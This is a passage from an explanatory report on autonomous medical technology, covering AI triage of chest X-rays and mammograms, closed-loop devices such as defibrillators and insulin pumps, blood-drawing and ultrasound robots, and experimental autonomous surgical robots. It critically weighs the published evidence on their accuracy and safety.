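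In the most extreme case in the same review, an Indian program cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays. According to Vasilev and colleagues' reconstruction, it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, or a third, yet about 99.9% of its "normal" reports were correct. A company could truthfully advertise both the share of work removed and the accuracy of its normal reports without disclosing how many abnormal X-rays the software missed.

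### What counts as a normal X-ray?

Radiologists have no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. An 80-year-old's might show a healed rib fracture, a slightly enlarged heart and some scarring from an old infection. One radiologist might list all three, and another might write "nothing of concern". Nash and colleagues explain that the 2023 Danish study distinguished "normal" images from "unremarkable" ones. A normal image showed no abnormality, not even a long-standing change or a harmless variation in anatomy, while an unremarkable one could show minor findings from a list drawn up beforehand.

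A strict definition of a normal image makes the software safer but less useful, especially in hospitals, where many patients are old or already ill. A loose definition lets the software clear more images, but it must then judge which abnormalities matter, which is much harder than detecting them. Recent chest surgery complicates that judgment further, because it can cause expected changes that would be alarming in another patient.

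The definition also affects the published accuracy. In their review, Vasilev and colleagues, who work for Moscow's health department, feature most prominently their own study of 575,549 screening X-rays. The software cleared 54.8% of the images and raised no false alarms, so all 260,058 images it flagged, or 45% of a general population, were abnormal. The same review puts the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays at between 1% and 20%. The Moscow result is plausible only if almost any departure from a textbook normal chest counted as abnormal, so it can't be compared directly with the Danish or British figures.

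Even a normal image may not be reassuring. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist can recommend the scan in the report, but software that analyses only the image will report it as normal, and the patient's own doctor has to realise that a scan may still be needed.

Screening mammograms are easier in this respect. Almost all the women have no symptoms, and the main task is to decide whether the image shows signs of breast cancer. Later events also help to show whether that decision was right, because a missed cancer will often appear at the next screening round or cause symptoms before then.

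### Where chest X-rays go out unread

In 2022, ChestLink received its CE mark, which a medical device needs before a company can sell it in the European Union. MedImaging International (2022) reported that ChestLink could take over 15% to 40% of a department's daily chest X-ray reporting. Oxipit starts each installation by running the software on the customer's old X-rays and reports, sometimes several years' worth, to estimate how many normal images it can clear there with high certainty.

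The clearest account of live use is Oxipit's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* (2022), which describes a centre in Kaunas, Lithuania, that examines employees, drivers and people going abroad. Tomas Budrys, the polyclinic's head of imaging, said that patients whose X-rays showed no abnormality were now cleared at once instead of waiting for the report. Most of these patients are healthy people having a routine check, so missed disease should be rarer than in a hospital.

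Oxipit put the share at 26% of all chest X-rays at the polyclinic and 40% of those from healthy patients. The polyclinic took about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, so 26% would be nearly 29,000. But ChestLink was working only in the occupational health centre, and the announcement doesn't include the number of reports it had issued there. The 26% figure is probably an estimate of what the software could do across the whole polyclinic. It is also four years old and comes from the company that sells the software.

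Other customers have kept a human reader. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands began working with Oxipit in 2018 and tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays. Oxipit reports that ChestLink could clear 15–20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital has not moved to autonomous reporting because it understands the law to require a physician to validate each result. British hospitals must also have a human sign off every report.

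The hospital in Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each used to need three to four minutes of a doctor's time. If software cleared 15–20% of them, doctors would save between 170 and 310 hours a year. This would help a short-staffed department, but it is a small fraction of one full-time job. Leiden is now studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would let the software clear many more images.

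More recent customers have also chosen less than full autonomy. According to Oxipit (2026), the German Medical Institute compared three companies' products on more than 700 cases and will use Oxipit's software to sort the queue and draft reports for radiologists to complete. At a clinic in Singapore, the family doctor can act on an X-ray that software has classified as normal, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. This gives patients most of the speed of autonomous reporting and still lets a radiologist catch mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' work.

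ChestLink may spread further now that Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, has bought its maker, Oxipit (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*).

### PRAIM: nearly half a million mammograms, all read by radiologists

Vara presents a German study called PRAIM as important evidence for its autonomous mammogram software. The study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and one of Vara's founders is the second author.

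The software helped the radiologists by tagging as "normal" the images it rated least suspicious, 56.7% of the total. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these images to be normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also called back fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, although chance could explain that difference. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so these rates come from a statistical model that adjusts for their choices. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that in some women would never have become dangerous.

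In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every image, including those tagged "normal", so its headline result does not show that clearing images without a radiologist is safe. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* makes the same criticism.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the images that the software tagged as normal. The software group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than the other group's, with 15% fewer women called back. Radiologists in the software group found only 20 cancers among the images tagged as normal, so clearing those images automatically would have missed those 20 but not the 204 that the safety net led radiologists to find.

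This calculation supports autonomous triage less than it first appears to, because a programme could use the safety net, have radiologists read every image, and find all 224 cancers. The case for clearing images automatically has to rest on the large number of recalls and hours of reading it took to find those 20 cancers. Radiologists called back 1,905 women whose images were tagged "normal", about 95 for every cancer found, compared with about seven in the software group as a whole. If each reading took the average of 39 seconds, reading all the images tagged "normal" twice took about 3,400 hours, or some 170 hours of radiologists' time per cancer.

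Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 images tagged "normal", about one in 5,800. The real number may be higher, for two reasons. First, the software and the radiologists will have missed some of the same cancers, which will be found only in the two to three years of follow-up that Eisemann and colleagues plan. Second, the tag may have made radiologists less careful. They found one cancer per 7,700 tagged images in the software group, but one per 4,300 in the group where neither radiologist used the software to report. Much of this gap could be due to chance, or to some radiologists switching to another program for the harder images. But radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on a tagged image, so it is also possible that they read these images less carefully.

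The time saved is also less than the study's reported 56.7% reduction in workload, which counts images, not reading time. Tagged images took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 for the rest. In the software group, they made up 59% of the images but only about 46% of the reading time.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing autonomous reading. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) describes how the mammograms of 31,301 women were assessed in two ways. In the standard reading, two radiologists read every image. In the second strategy, the company's Transpara software classed low-risk images as normal, and radiologists read only the rest, with the software's help. This strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.3, but it also raised the share of women called back from 4.8%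 to 5.5%. It missed 11 cancers, about ten of which had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists in the standard reading. No woman depended on the software alone, and Transpara is not certified for autonomous use.

### Vara's certification and the system that can switch it off

Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that its software was the first in the world certified to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with a lump or other symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every image that the software does not clear. According to The Next Web, Vara has not named the organisation that assessed the product.

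Vara credits the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON, which works at the level of the screening site:

- ATMON sets the threshold for each site and checks how the software is performing against it.
- It tracks changes in the X-ray machines, faults in the system and daily performance signals, as well as the rates at which the site finds cancer and calls women back.
- If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON turns off autonomous reporting at that site, and radiologists go back to reading every image.

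Experience with other software shows why each site needs its own threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammogram software at 12 NHS sites. The software had done well on 115,973 old mammograms, but new ones differed enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A system like ATMON should detect such a change quickly, because a new X-ray machine that shifts the scores will also shift the share of images that the software clears each day.

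A screening site would have trouble noticing a gradual rise in missed cancers. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. About once every five months, at the PRAIM rate, the software would wrongly clear a cancer that radiologists could have found. If that rate rose fivefold, the site would find about one cancer fewer each month, but the monthly total varies by more than that through chance alone. To find the problem sooner, radiologists would have to re-read a sample of the cleared images, and the sample would need to be large because the misses are rare.

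Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares the system to an aircraft's autopilot, which handles the long, steady stretches of a flight and returns control to the pilot when conditions change. The comparison is generous, because a pilot stays in the cockpit and can notice trouble before the autopilot does, while a radiologist who never sees the cleared images relies on ATMON for a warning.

### Why screening programmes still keep one reader

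Since September, European screening programmes have been free to adopt Vara's autonomous mode, subject to national guidelines, but Vara does not expect them to do so soon. The guidelines would have to change first, and the people who write them have little evidence about women whose mammograms nobody has read. Installing the software is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Vara says that more than half of Germany's screening programme already uses it in other ways.

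There is much better evidence for a more cautious step, in which software reduces the number of radiologists reading a mammogram from two to one. In the Capital Region of Denmark, software picks out the roughly 70% of mammograms with the lowest risk, and one experienced radiologist reads them instead of two. University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* reports that this has cut the radiologists' workload by 33.4%. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, also presented a simulation on past mammograms in which software alone read the lowest-risk group. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for radiologists, and there were 25% fewer false alarms.

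Sweden has tested the one-reader approach in a randomised trial called MASAI, with about 106,000 women. Software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next and so include many that the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with standard reading. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is good evidence that the software did no harm. Autonomous triage has not yet been tested this way. A programme that adopted it would need to count the interval cancers among women whose images no radiologist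 had seen, which would take about two years.

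## Which devices already treat the body without waiting for a person?

Machines were treating patients without waiting for a doctor long before software could read an X-ray. Surgeons implanted the first automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980. It had to act alone because the heart rhythms it treats can kill within minutes, often far from a hospital. Automated insulin pumps, which came later, act alone because a person with diabetes needs small dose corrections day and night, and no clinician could sit with one patient to make them.

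Both are closed-loop devices, which measure a signal from the body, calculate a response, carry it out and measure again. A clinician chooses the settings in advance and can review the device's records later, but nobody approves individual shocks or doses.

### How a defibrillator decides to give a shock

An implanted defibrillator is a small generator under the skin, usually with a wire that runs through a vein into the heart. The wire picks up the electrical signal of each heartbeat, and the device measures the time between beats. The most dangerous rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers, the ventricles, quiver instead of pumping, and the patient collapses within seconds.

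A fast heartbeat is not always dangerous. It can come from exercise or from atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers that is rarely an immediate threat to life. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* (Gausz, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of program for telling these rhythms from dangerous ones. Single-chamber programs use only the signal from the ventricle. They can check, for instance, whether the fast rhythm began suddenly or whether the shape of each beat matches the patient's normal one. Dual-chamber programs also use a signal from the upper chambers, which shows whether the fast rhythm starts there.

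If the rhythm still looks dangerous after a set delay, the device gives either a burst of rapid pacing, which can interrupt some abnormal rhythms painlessly, or a high-energy shock. It then checks the rhythm again and repeats the treatment if the dangerous rhythm continues.

The doctor sets the heart rate that triggers treatment and how long the device waits before delivering it. NEJM Clinician describes a manufacturer-funded 2012 trial that randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings.

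| Setting | Delay at 170–199 beats a minute | Delay at 200–249 | Delay at 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

*Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* reports that in several large randomised trials, restricting treatment to the most severe rhythms reduced unnecessary treatment and substantially reduced deaths. A likely reason is that many fast rhythms stop by themselves if the device waits.

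The device's typical error is the inappropriate shock, given when the patient has no dangerous rhythm. According to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, the causes include atrial fibrillation that drives the ventricles too fast, faulty wires, and "oversensing", in which the device counts another part of the heart's electrical signal as an extra beat. The patient is often awake, and the shock can be traumatic.

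Inappropriate treatment by implanted defibrillators is common. Olde Nordkamp, Wilde and Knops (2024), in *Inappropriate therapy and shock rates between the subcutaneous and transvenous implantable*, analysed a trial of 849 patients that compared defibrillators wired through a vein with ones wired just under the skin. In each group, 42 patients, or about one in ten, had inappropriate treatment. A newer design places the wire behind the breastbone. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports a 7.1% rate of inappropriate shocks in the first year, down from 9.8% in an earlier trial. The manufacturer had added a filter for signals from the heart's upper chambers, though better surgical technique and choice of patients may also have helped.

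In one older trial, patients who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die as those who had not. Part of this link probably reflects how ill the patients already were. Several shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were linked to a worse outlook, but shocks from a broken wire were not. If the shocks themselves caused most of the harm, both kinds should have been harmful. The randomised trials of restrictive settings are better evidence, and they suggest that unnecessary treatment does kill some patients. Doctors accept the device anyway because ventricular fibrillation is usually fatal without it.

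### How an insulin pump sets its own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and coma within hours.

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to a control program. Injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so the program must predict where glucose is heading and allow for insulin the pump has already delivered. It then raises, lowers or stops the flow. With a reading every five minutes, it makes 288 such decisions a day. The program can't exceed a maximum rate, and it cuts the flow when glucose is low or falling towards a low level. If it loses the sensor's signal, it goes back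 to a preset dose or hands control to the wearer.

With most systems, the wearer still has to enter the amount of carbohydrate before eating, because food raises glucose faster than the insulin can lower it. The wearer also replaces the sensor and the pump's tubing, responds to alarms, and eats sugar if their glucose falls too low, since the pump can withhold insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered.

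*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month randomised trial at 32 centres, with participants aged 2 to 80. Among those whose diabetes was poorly controlled at the start, automated pumps lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among the other participants, those with pumps spent about 70 fewer minutes a day (4.8% of the day) with low glucose. Some people on injections had no continuous sensor, so part of the benefit may come from the sensor rather than the automatic dosing.

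The typical error is a dose based on a false reading. If the sensor reads too high, the pump delivers insulin the wearer does not need. In the pump group, severe hypoglycaemia from any cause occurred 1.82 times per 100 patient-years, a rough upper limit on how often such doses did serious harm. But only 129 people used pumps, for six months, so that rate represents about one episode, and a larger trial could easily find a different rate.

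Automated pumps also help people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found that the pumps kept patients' glucose in the normal range for more than five extra hours a day.

Researchers are now testing insulin pumps that need no information about meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully closed-loop system in 26 adults on dialysis. Their blood glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with their usual insulin. One participant had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period, but the control program was not running at the time. A patient who relies on the machine for every decision is still at risk when it stops, and may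 be out of practice at managing without it.

### Brain stimulation that follows the patient's symptoms

In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and an implanted generator sends pulses through them to ease stiffness, slowness and tremor. Conventional stimulation stays at the same strength until someone changes it, although symptoms rise and fall through the day as each dose of medicine takes effect and wears off.

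Adaptive stimulation adjusts the strength automatically. The electrodes also record beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when the medicine is wearing off. In one mode, the generator uses a single threshold and responds quickly to short bursts of beta activity. In the other, it uses two thresholds. It slowly raises the stimulation when beta activity is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the activity is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between. The clinician sets the thresholds and the highest and lowest strengths allowed.

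The FDA approved the first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's, made by Medtronic, in February 2025. More than 40,000 people already had an implant that a clinician could switch to the new mode, according to Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals*. By October, just over 1,000 patients had received it, about one in 40 of those who could have (Medtronic, 2025).

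The main trial, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), enrolled people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that 68 people entered and 40 took part in about ten months of follow-up. EMJ's *Personalised Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* reports no serious complications from the device in that time, and almost all the side effects of stimulation cleared up during the initial adjustment. The trial is good evidence that the treatment is tolerable for people it suits, but weaker evidence that it works better than constant stimulation, because participants knew which treatment they were getting and those who disliked it could leave before the follow-up.

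An adaptive deep brain stimulator typically goes wrong when it reads electrical interference as a change in the brain and adjusts the stimulation the wrong way. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* reports this problem in a study of eight patients, too few to show how often it happens. Six of the eight chose to stay on the adaptive mode, though only three showed a significant improvement individually. A wrong adjustment may bring back symptoms or cause unwanted movements, but a clinician can return the patient to constant stimulation.

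### Robots that draw blood and scan joints

Some newer machines handle the body to examine it. The most independent is Aletta, a robot that takes blood from the arm, made by the Dutch company Vitestro. A phlebotomist, a person trained to draw blood, loads the labelled tubes and starts the session. Aletta finds a vein with near-infrared light and ultrasound, and uses Doppler ultrasound, which measures blood flow, to check that it is not an artery. It then applies the tourniquet, inserts the needle, fills the tubes and puts on the bandage.

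The FDA authorised Aletta, a blood-drawing machine, on 19 August 2026 for adults at outpatient clinics (FDA, 2026). One phlebotomist may oversee up to three machines, and so supervises the draws without having to approve each step, a role known as being "on the loop". Aletta does not attempt a draw if it finds no suitable vein, and the needle detaches if the patient moves too much. European clinics have had the machine for longer, and the journalist Albert (2025) reported the company's figure of more than 6,000 draws by July 2025.

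epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) summarises the published trial, which Vitestro's industry funding supported at three Dutch hospital departments. Aletta succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5% of 1,633 patients, compared with published rates of 93% to 97% for trained American phlebotomists. It found no suitable vein in another 110 people, and counting them lowers the success rate to 88.5%. Those patients lost little, because a phlebotomist drew their blood instead. Adverse events, mostly fainting or near-fainting, occurred in 0.6% of draws, and all were mild.

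Among people who said their veins were difficult, the machine succeeded at the first attempt 92.7% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for phlebotomists. However, the machine's figure leaves out everyone in whom it found no vein, who were probably the hardest cases, and the phlebotomists' figure comes from outside the trial. Vitestro had earlier presented a figure of 99% for this group at a conference, so the apparent advantage shrank once the full results were in.

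The company's chief medical officer, Luuk Giesen, compares the arrangement to the self-service tills in a supermarket. In Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026), he says patients should always be able to choose a person. After trying the robot, 18% of the trial's participants said they would prefer a person next time.

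Robotic ultrasound is less independent, because clinicians still make the decisions. ARTHUR, made by the Danish company ROPCA, moves a probe over the joints of the hand, and a program called DIANA scores the images for inflammation. The robot has had a European CE mark since 2022 and had scanned patients more than 5,400 times when the FDA cleared both products in the summer of 2026, according to DI Europe's *FDA Clears ROPCA’s Automated Ultrasound Robot and AI Software*. A British patient leaflet, Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust's *ARTHUR ultrasound scan* (2026), tells patients that a member of staff will be nearby, their doctors will review all the results, and they can refuse the scan.

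That review is necessary. Ammitzbøll-Danielsen, Østergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and reliability of robotic ultrasonography and artificial intelligence-driven synovitis assessment*, tested the system on 29 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 20 healthy people. Its accuracy in detecting arthritis was 59%, the same as if it had declared all 49 people ill. On a 66-point scale of inflammation, its median score was 18 for the patients and 16.5 for the healthy people. An expert's scores were 10 and 3, but the expert knew who was ill. Ammitzbøll-Danielsen and colleagues conclude that the versions they tested are not ready for daily practice.

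A newer version of the robot did better in *Automated ultrasound system ARTHUR V.2.0 with AI analysis DIANA V.2.0* (Frederiksen, Hammer and colleagues, 2025). The robot scanned 564 of 660 joints in 30 patients, and the system agreed with a rheumatologist 87% of the time on whether a joint's lining was healthy or diseased. However, all 30 patients had arthritis, so the study did not show whether the system would now recognise a healthy person.

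Other ultrasound robots are at an earlier stage. *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening* describes a machine that checks for a dangerous bulge in the body's largest artery. The operator marks the area and confirms how hard the probe may press. The robot then scans the area, selects the best images and measures the artery. In tests on ten healthy volunteers, the researchers showed that it can find and measure the artery, but they have not yet shown that it can detect a diseased one.

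### Does the precedent carry over to X-rays and surgery?

Insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators show that a machine can acceptably treat a patient without a person's approval. Someone who accepts an implant that can shock the heart needs another reason to object to software that checks a photograph of the eye and reports no disease. But they are a precedent only for machines that share the features that made the pumps and defibrillators acceptable.

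The clearest reason to let a defibrillator act alone is urgency, which hardly applies to screening, since a mammogram can wait a few days for a radiologist. Insulin pumps act alone because no clinician can be there, and that reason fits image-reading software better. It often holds in a family doctor's clinic with no eye specialist, but much less in a breast screening programme where two radiologists already read every image. Aletta also lacks the older devices' justification, since people draw blood perfectly well. The FDA instead cited a shortage of phlebotomists, and the case for clearing X-rays automatically is similar. A shortage can be a good reason, but it depends on staffing and budgets, and a hospital could end it by hiring more people.

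The older devices also respond to a signal that is fairly directly linked to the treatment, such as heart rhythm or glucose level. Retinal software comes close, because it checks for known signs of one disease. A chest X-ray has no single signal of this kind, because it can show dozens of conditions.

An even bigger difference is how soon an error is detected. An insulin pump takes another reading within minutes, so if one dose is slightly too large, it can reduce the next. A defibrillator checks the heart again after each shock, and a patient who receives a shock by mistake will notice. When software wrongly clears an X-ray, the patient goes home reassured, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the disease causes symptoms. Re-reading a sample of the cleared images therefore has to serve as the check that a pump gets from its next reading.

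Hard limits are easier to carry over to diagnostic software than prior consent is. Retinal software can reject a poor photograph, just as Aletta rejects a poor vein, and autonomous triage software can only clear an image, not order treatment. But a person with an implant has discussed it with a doctor and agreed to the operation, whereas someone who has an X-ray may not know that software will write the report.

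In surgery, consent is less of an obstacle, because patients already agree to each operation and could agree to a robot's part in it. Urgency rarely justifies autonomy, since a surgeon is normally in the room. The other conditions depend on the task. On rigid bone, engineers can stop the tool from leaving a set boundary. In soft tissue, the robot may be unable to measure what matters most, such as whether a strand is scar tissue or a bile duct. Aletta can release its needle and leave little more than a bruise, but stopping a surgical robot does not undo a cut already made.

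## How much of an operation can a robot perform by itself?

Surgical robots can carry out single steps of an operation by themselves, but none has yet performed a whole operation alone. Robots on the market can, for example, mill a thigh bone to fit an artificial hip or cut away prostate tissue with a jet of water. In each case a surgeon makes or approves the plan and watches the robot carry it out. Experimental robots have attempted harder steps in animals, including stitching a pig's bowel and cutting off a rabbit's appendix, but surgeons prepared the animals and supervised the robots.

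### What robots on the market do

Lee and colleagues searched FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 different surgical robots. Of these, 42 (86%) are at Level 1 on their scale, under the surgeon's continuous control. Four carry out set tasks (Level 2), and another three also plan for the individual patient (Level 3). The table lists these seven.

| Robot | Level | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|
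| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes some set movements while a doctor steers instruments through blood vessels with a joystick |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a map |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements during knee surgery |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
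| TSolution One | 3 | Plans the cavity for an artificial joint and mills the bone |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Plans and carries out the removal of hair follicles for transplant |

Only AquaBeam, TSolution One and ARTAS remove tissue by themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* cites the same percentages but gives suturing as an example of what Level 3 robots can do. None of these three robots can suture, so the example overstates what the robots hospitals can buy are able to do.

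The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, does none of the things in the table, because it only copies the surgeon's hand movements. According to *Surgery 4.0*, most of what people call robotic surgery is this kind of remote handling. A surgeon will therefore usually control every movement in an operation offered to a patient as "robotic surgery".

Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots" because, it says, every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues argue that this description no longer fits every cleared system, because TSolution One mills bone while the surgeon only watches.

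Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots. They found data more often for the more independent robots (all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2). The search ended in December 2023, so the review leaves out anything the FDA has cleared in the past three years.

### Why robots cut bone before soft tissue

A bone-milling robot follows a plan that people can finish before the operation starts. Software designs the cavity for the implant from a CT scan, and the surgeon checks the design. In the operating room, the surgeon matches the bone's actual position to the scan, a step called registration. The robot can then cut along the programmed path because the bone is still the same shape as in the scan.

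CyberKnife is a robot that destroys tumours with focused radiation, a treatment called radiosurgery. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) described it as having the most advanced autonomous capabilities of any surgical robot at the time. CyberKnife treats tumours in the brain and spine, where bone holds the target fairly still, and it never touches the tissue.

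Soft tissue shifts as the patient breathes, stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and changes shape with every stitch. A plan based on the previous day's scan may be wrong before the first cut, so the robot has to measure the tissue repeatedly during the operation and adjust its plan.

A robot may also be unable to measure how hard it is pulling on tissue. In keyhole surgery, the instrument passes through a port in the abdominal wall and presses against the port as it moves. Saeidi and colleagues used a robot with its force sensor on the arm, outside the body, so the sensor could not distinguish this pressure from the pull on the tissue.

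Engineers have tried two main ways of getting robots to handle soft tissue. In the older one, they write the procedure as rules for measuring the tissue, placing each stitch and deciding when to replan. In the newer one, they record surgeons at work and train a neural network to produce similar movements.

### How SRT-H learned part of a gallbladder operation

SRT-H, developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known example of the newer approach. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it to perform part of a cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder, which surgeons in the United States do about 700,000 times a year. The surgeon exposes the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it, then closes both with small clips and cuts them. SRT-H does the clipping and cutting, using a research version of the da Vinci robot.

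The system has two neural networks. The high-level network uses the camera images to choose the next step, such as applying another clip, and outputs it as an instruction in ordinary words. The low-level network uses that instruction and the images to control the movements of the robot's arms.

The high-level network also produces an instruction for correcting mistakes, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a yes-or-no signal called a correction flag. When the flag is on, the low-level network receives the correction instead of the normal instruction. In one test, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and a correction redirected it to only one.

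The robot needed examples of mistakes to learn how to correct them. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the person controlling the robot deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover. *ImitateCholec* is a public dataset of about the same size that covers the same part of the operation. It divides the work into 17 tasks and contains about 20 hours of recordings, including video from several cameras and the movements of the robot's arms.

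Recovering from mistakes is important because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of completing each task and can't recover when it fails. It would complete all 17 tasks only about 42% of the time. To complete them all 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each one.

Connecting the two networks with words also means that a surgeon can understand the instructions and could replace a bad one by speaking. This would be much harder with a single network that turned images directly into movements.

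### What eight successes out of eight can show

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training. It completed the clipping and cutting on all eight without anyone taking over the controls. Electronics360 reports that it was slower than a human surgeon, with comparable results. The robot did not expose the duct and artery or separate the gallbladder from the liver, so Electronics360 overstates its ability in saying that it could perform "gallbladder surgery with 100% accuracy".

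The gallbladders were also outside the body, so they did not move with breathing and a cut artery could not bleed. In one demonstration, the researchers used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still worked well although it had not trained on images like these. But the dye tested only whether the robot could cope with a change in appearance. Real bleeding can hide the artery completely, and someone has to stop it quickly.

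Eight attempts are too few to measure reliability. A robot that failed one time in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 43% of the time. The result is good evidence that a robot can learn a sequence of 17 delicate tasks, but we can infer little from it about how often the robot would fail in a hospital.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists weaker real-robot results for SRT-H on three single tasks. The robot applied the first clip in three out of three attempts, applied the third clip in two out of three, and cut the duct in two out of three. These results come from Kim and colleagues' own study, in which the researchers removed the small cameras on the robot's wrists to see how much they mattered, so they are not a new test of the full system. The robot seems to have been less reliable with only the main camera, although nine attempts are again very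 few.

Zbinden and colleagues were testing a simulator, a video-generating model that predicts what the camera will show after each movement. In the simulator, SRT-H succeeded in eight of the nine attempts. Simulators could let researchers test a surgical robot thousands of times without using an animal, but this one overestimates how often the robot succeeds. On a set of simpler suturing tasks with other control programs, its success rates were too high by an average of 14 percentage points. It sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it.

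### Cutting out a tumour that the robot can't see

The duct and the artery are in view when SRT-H clips them. A tumour deep in the kidney is harder to remove, because healthy tissue hides it while the surgeon cuts underneath. The surgeon aims to remove the tumour inside a thin layer of healthy tissue. Cutting into the tumour may leave cancer cells behind, and the surgeon may not find out until the laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later.

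In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that estimates the position of a kidney tumour hidden beneath the surface. Before the operation, they build a computer model of the patient's kidney from a CT scan and simulate how it might change shape as the robot cuts. They train a neural network on these simulations to locate the whole tumour from a partial view of the kidney's surface. During the operation, the robot takes a new 3D image of the surface and updates its plan, and a person checks each update. The robot cuts with an electric tool and lifts the loosened tissue with a vacuum gripper.

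The robot removed eight tumours in a row from kidneys made of gel, and none of its 77 cuts entered a tumour. The planned layer of healthy tissue around each tumour was 6 mm thick, and the robot's average error was 1.6 mm. Kilmer and colleagues report that surgeons leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in 5.5% of such operations. At that rate, a surgeon would get eight clean results in a row about 64% of the time, so the robot has matched surgeons in a small and much easier test but has not been shown to be better.

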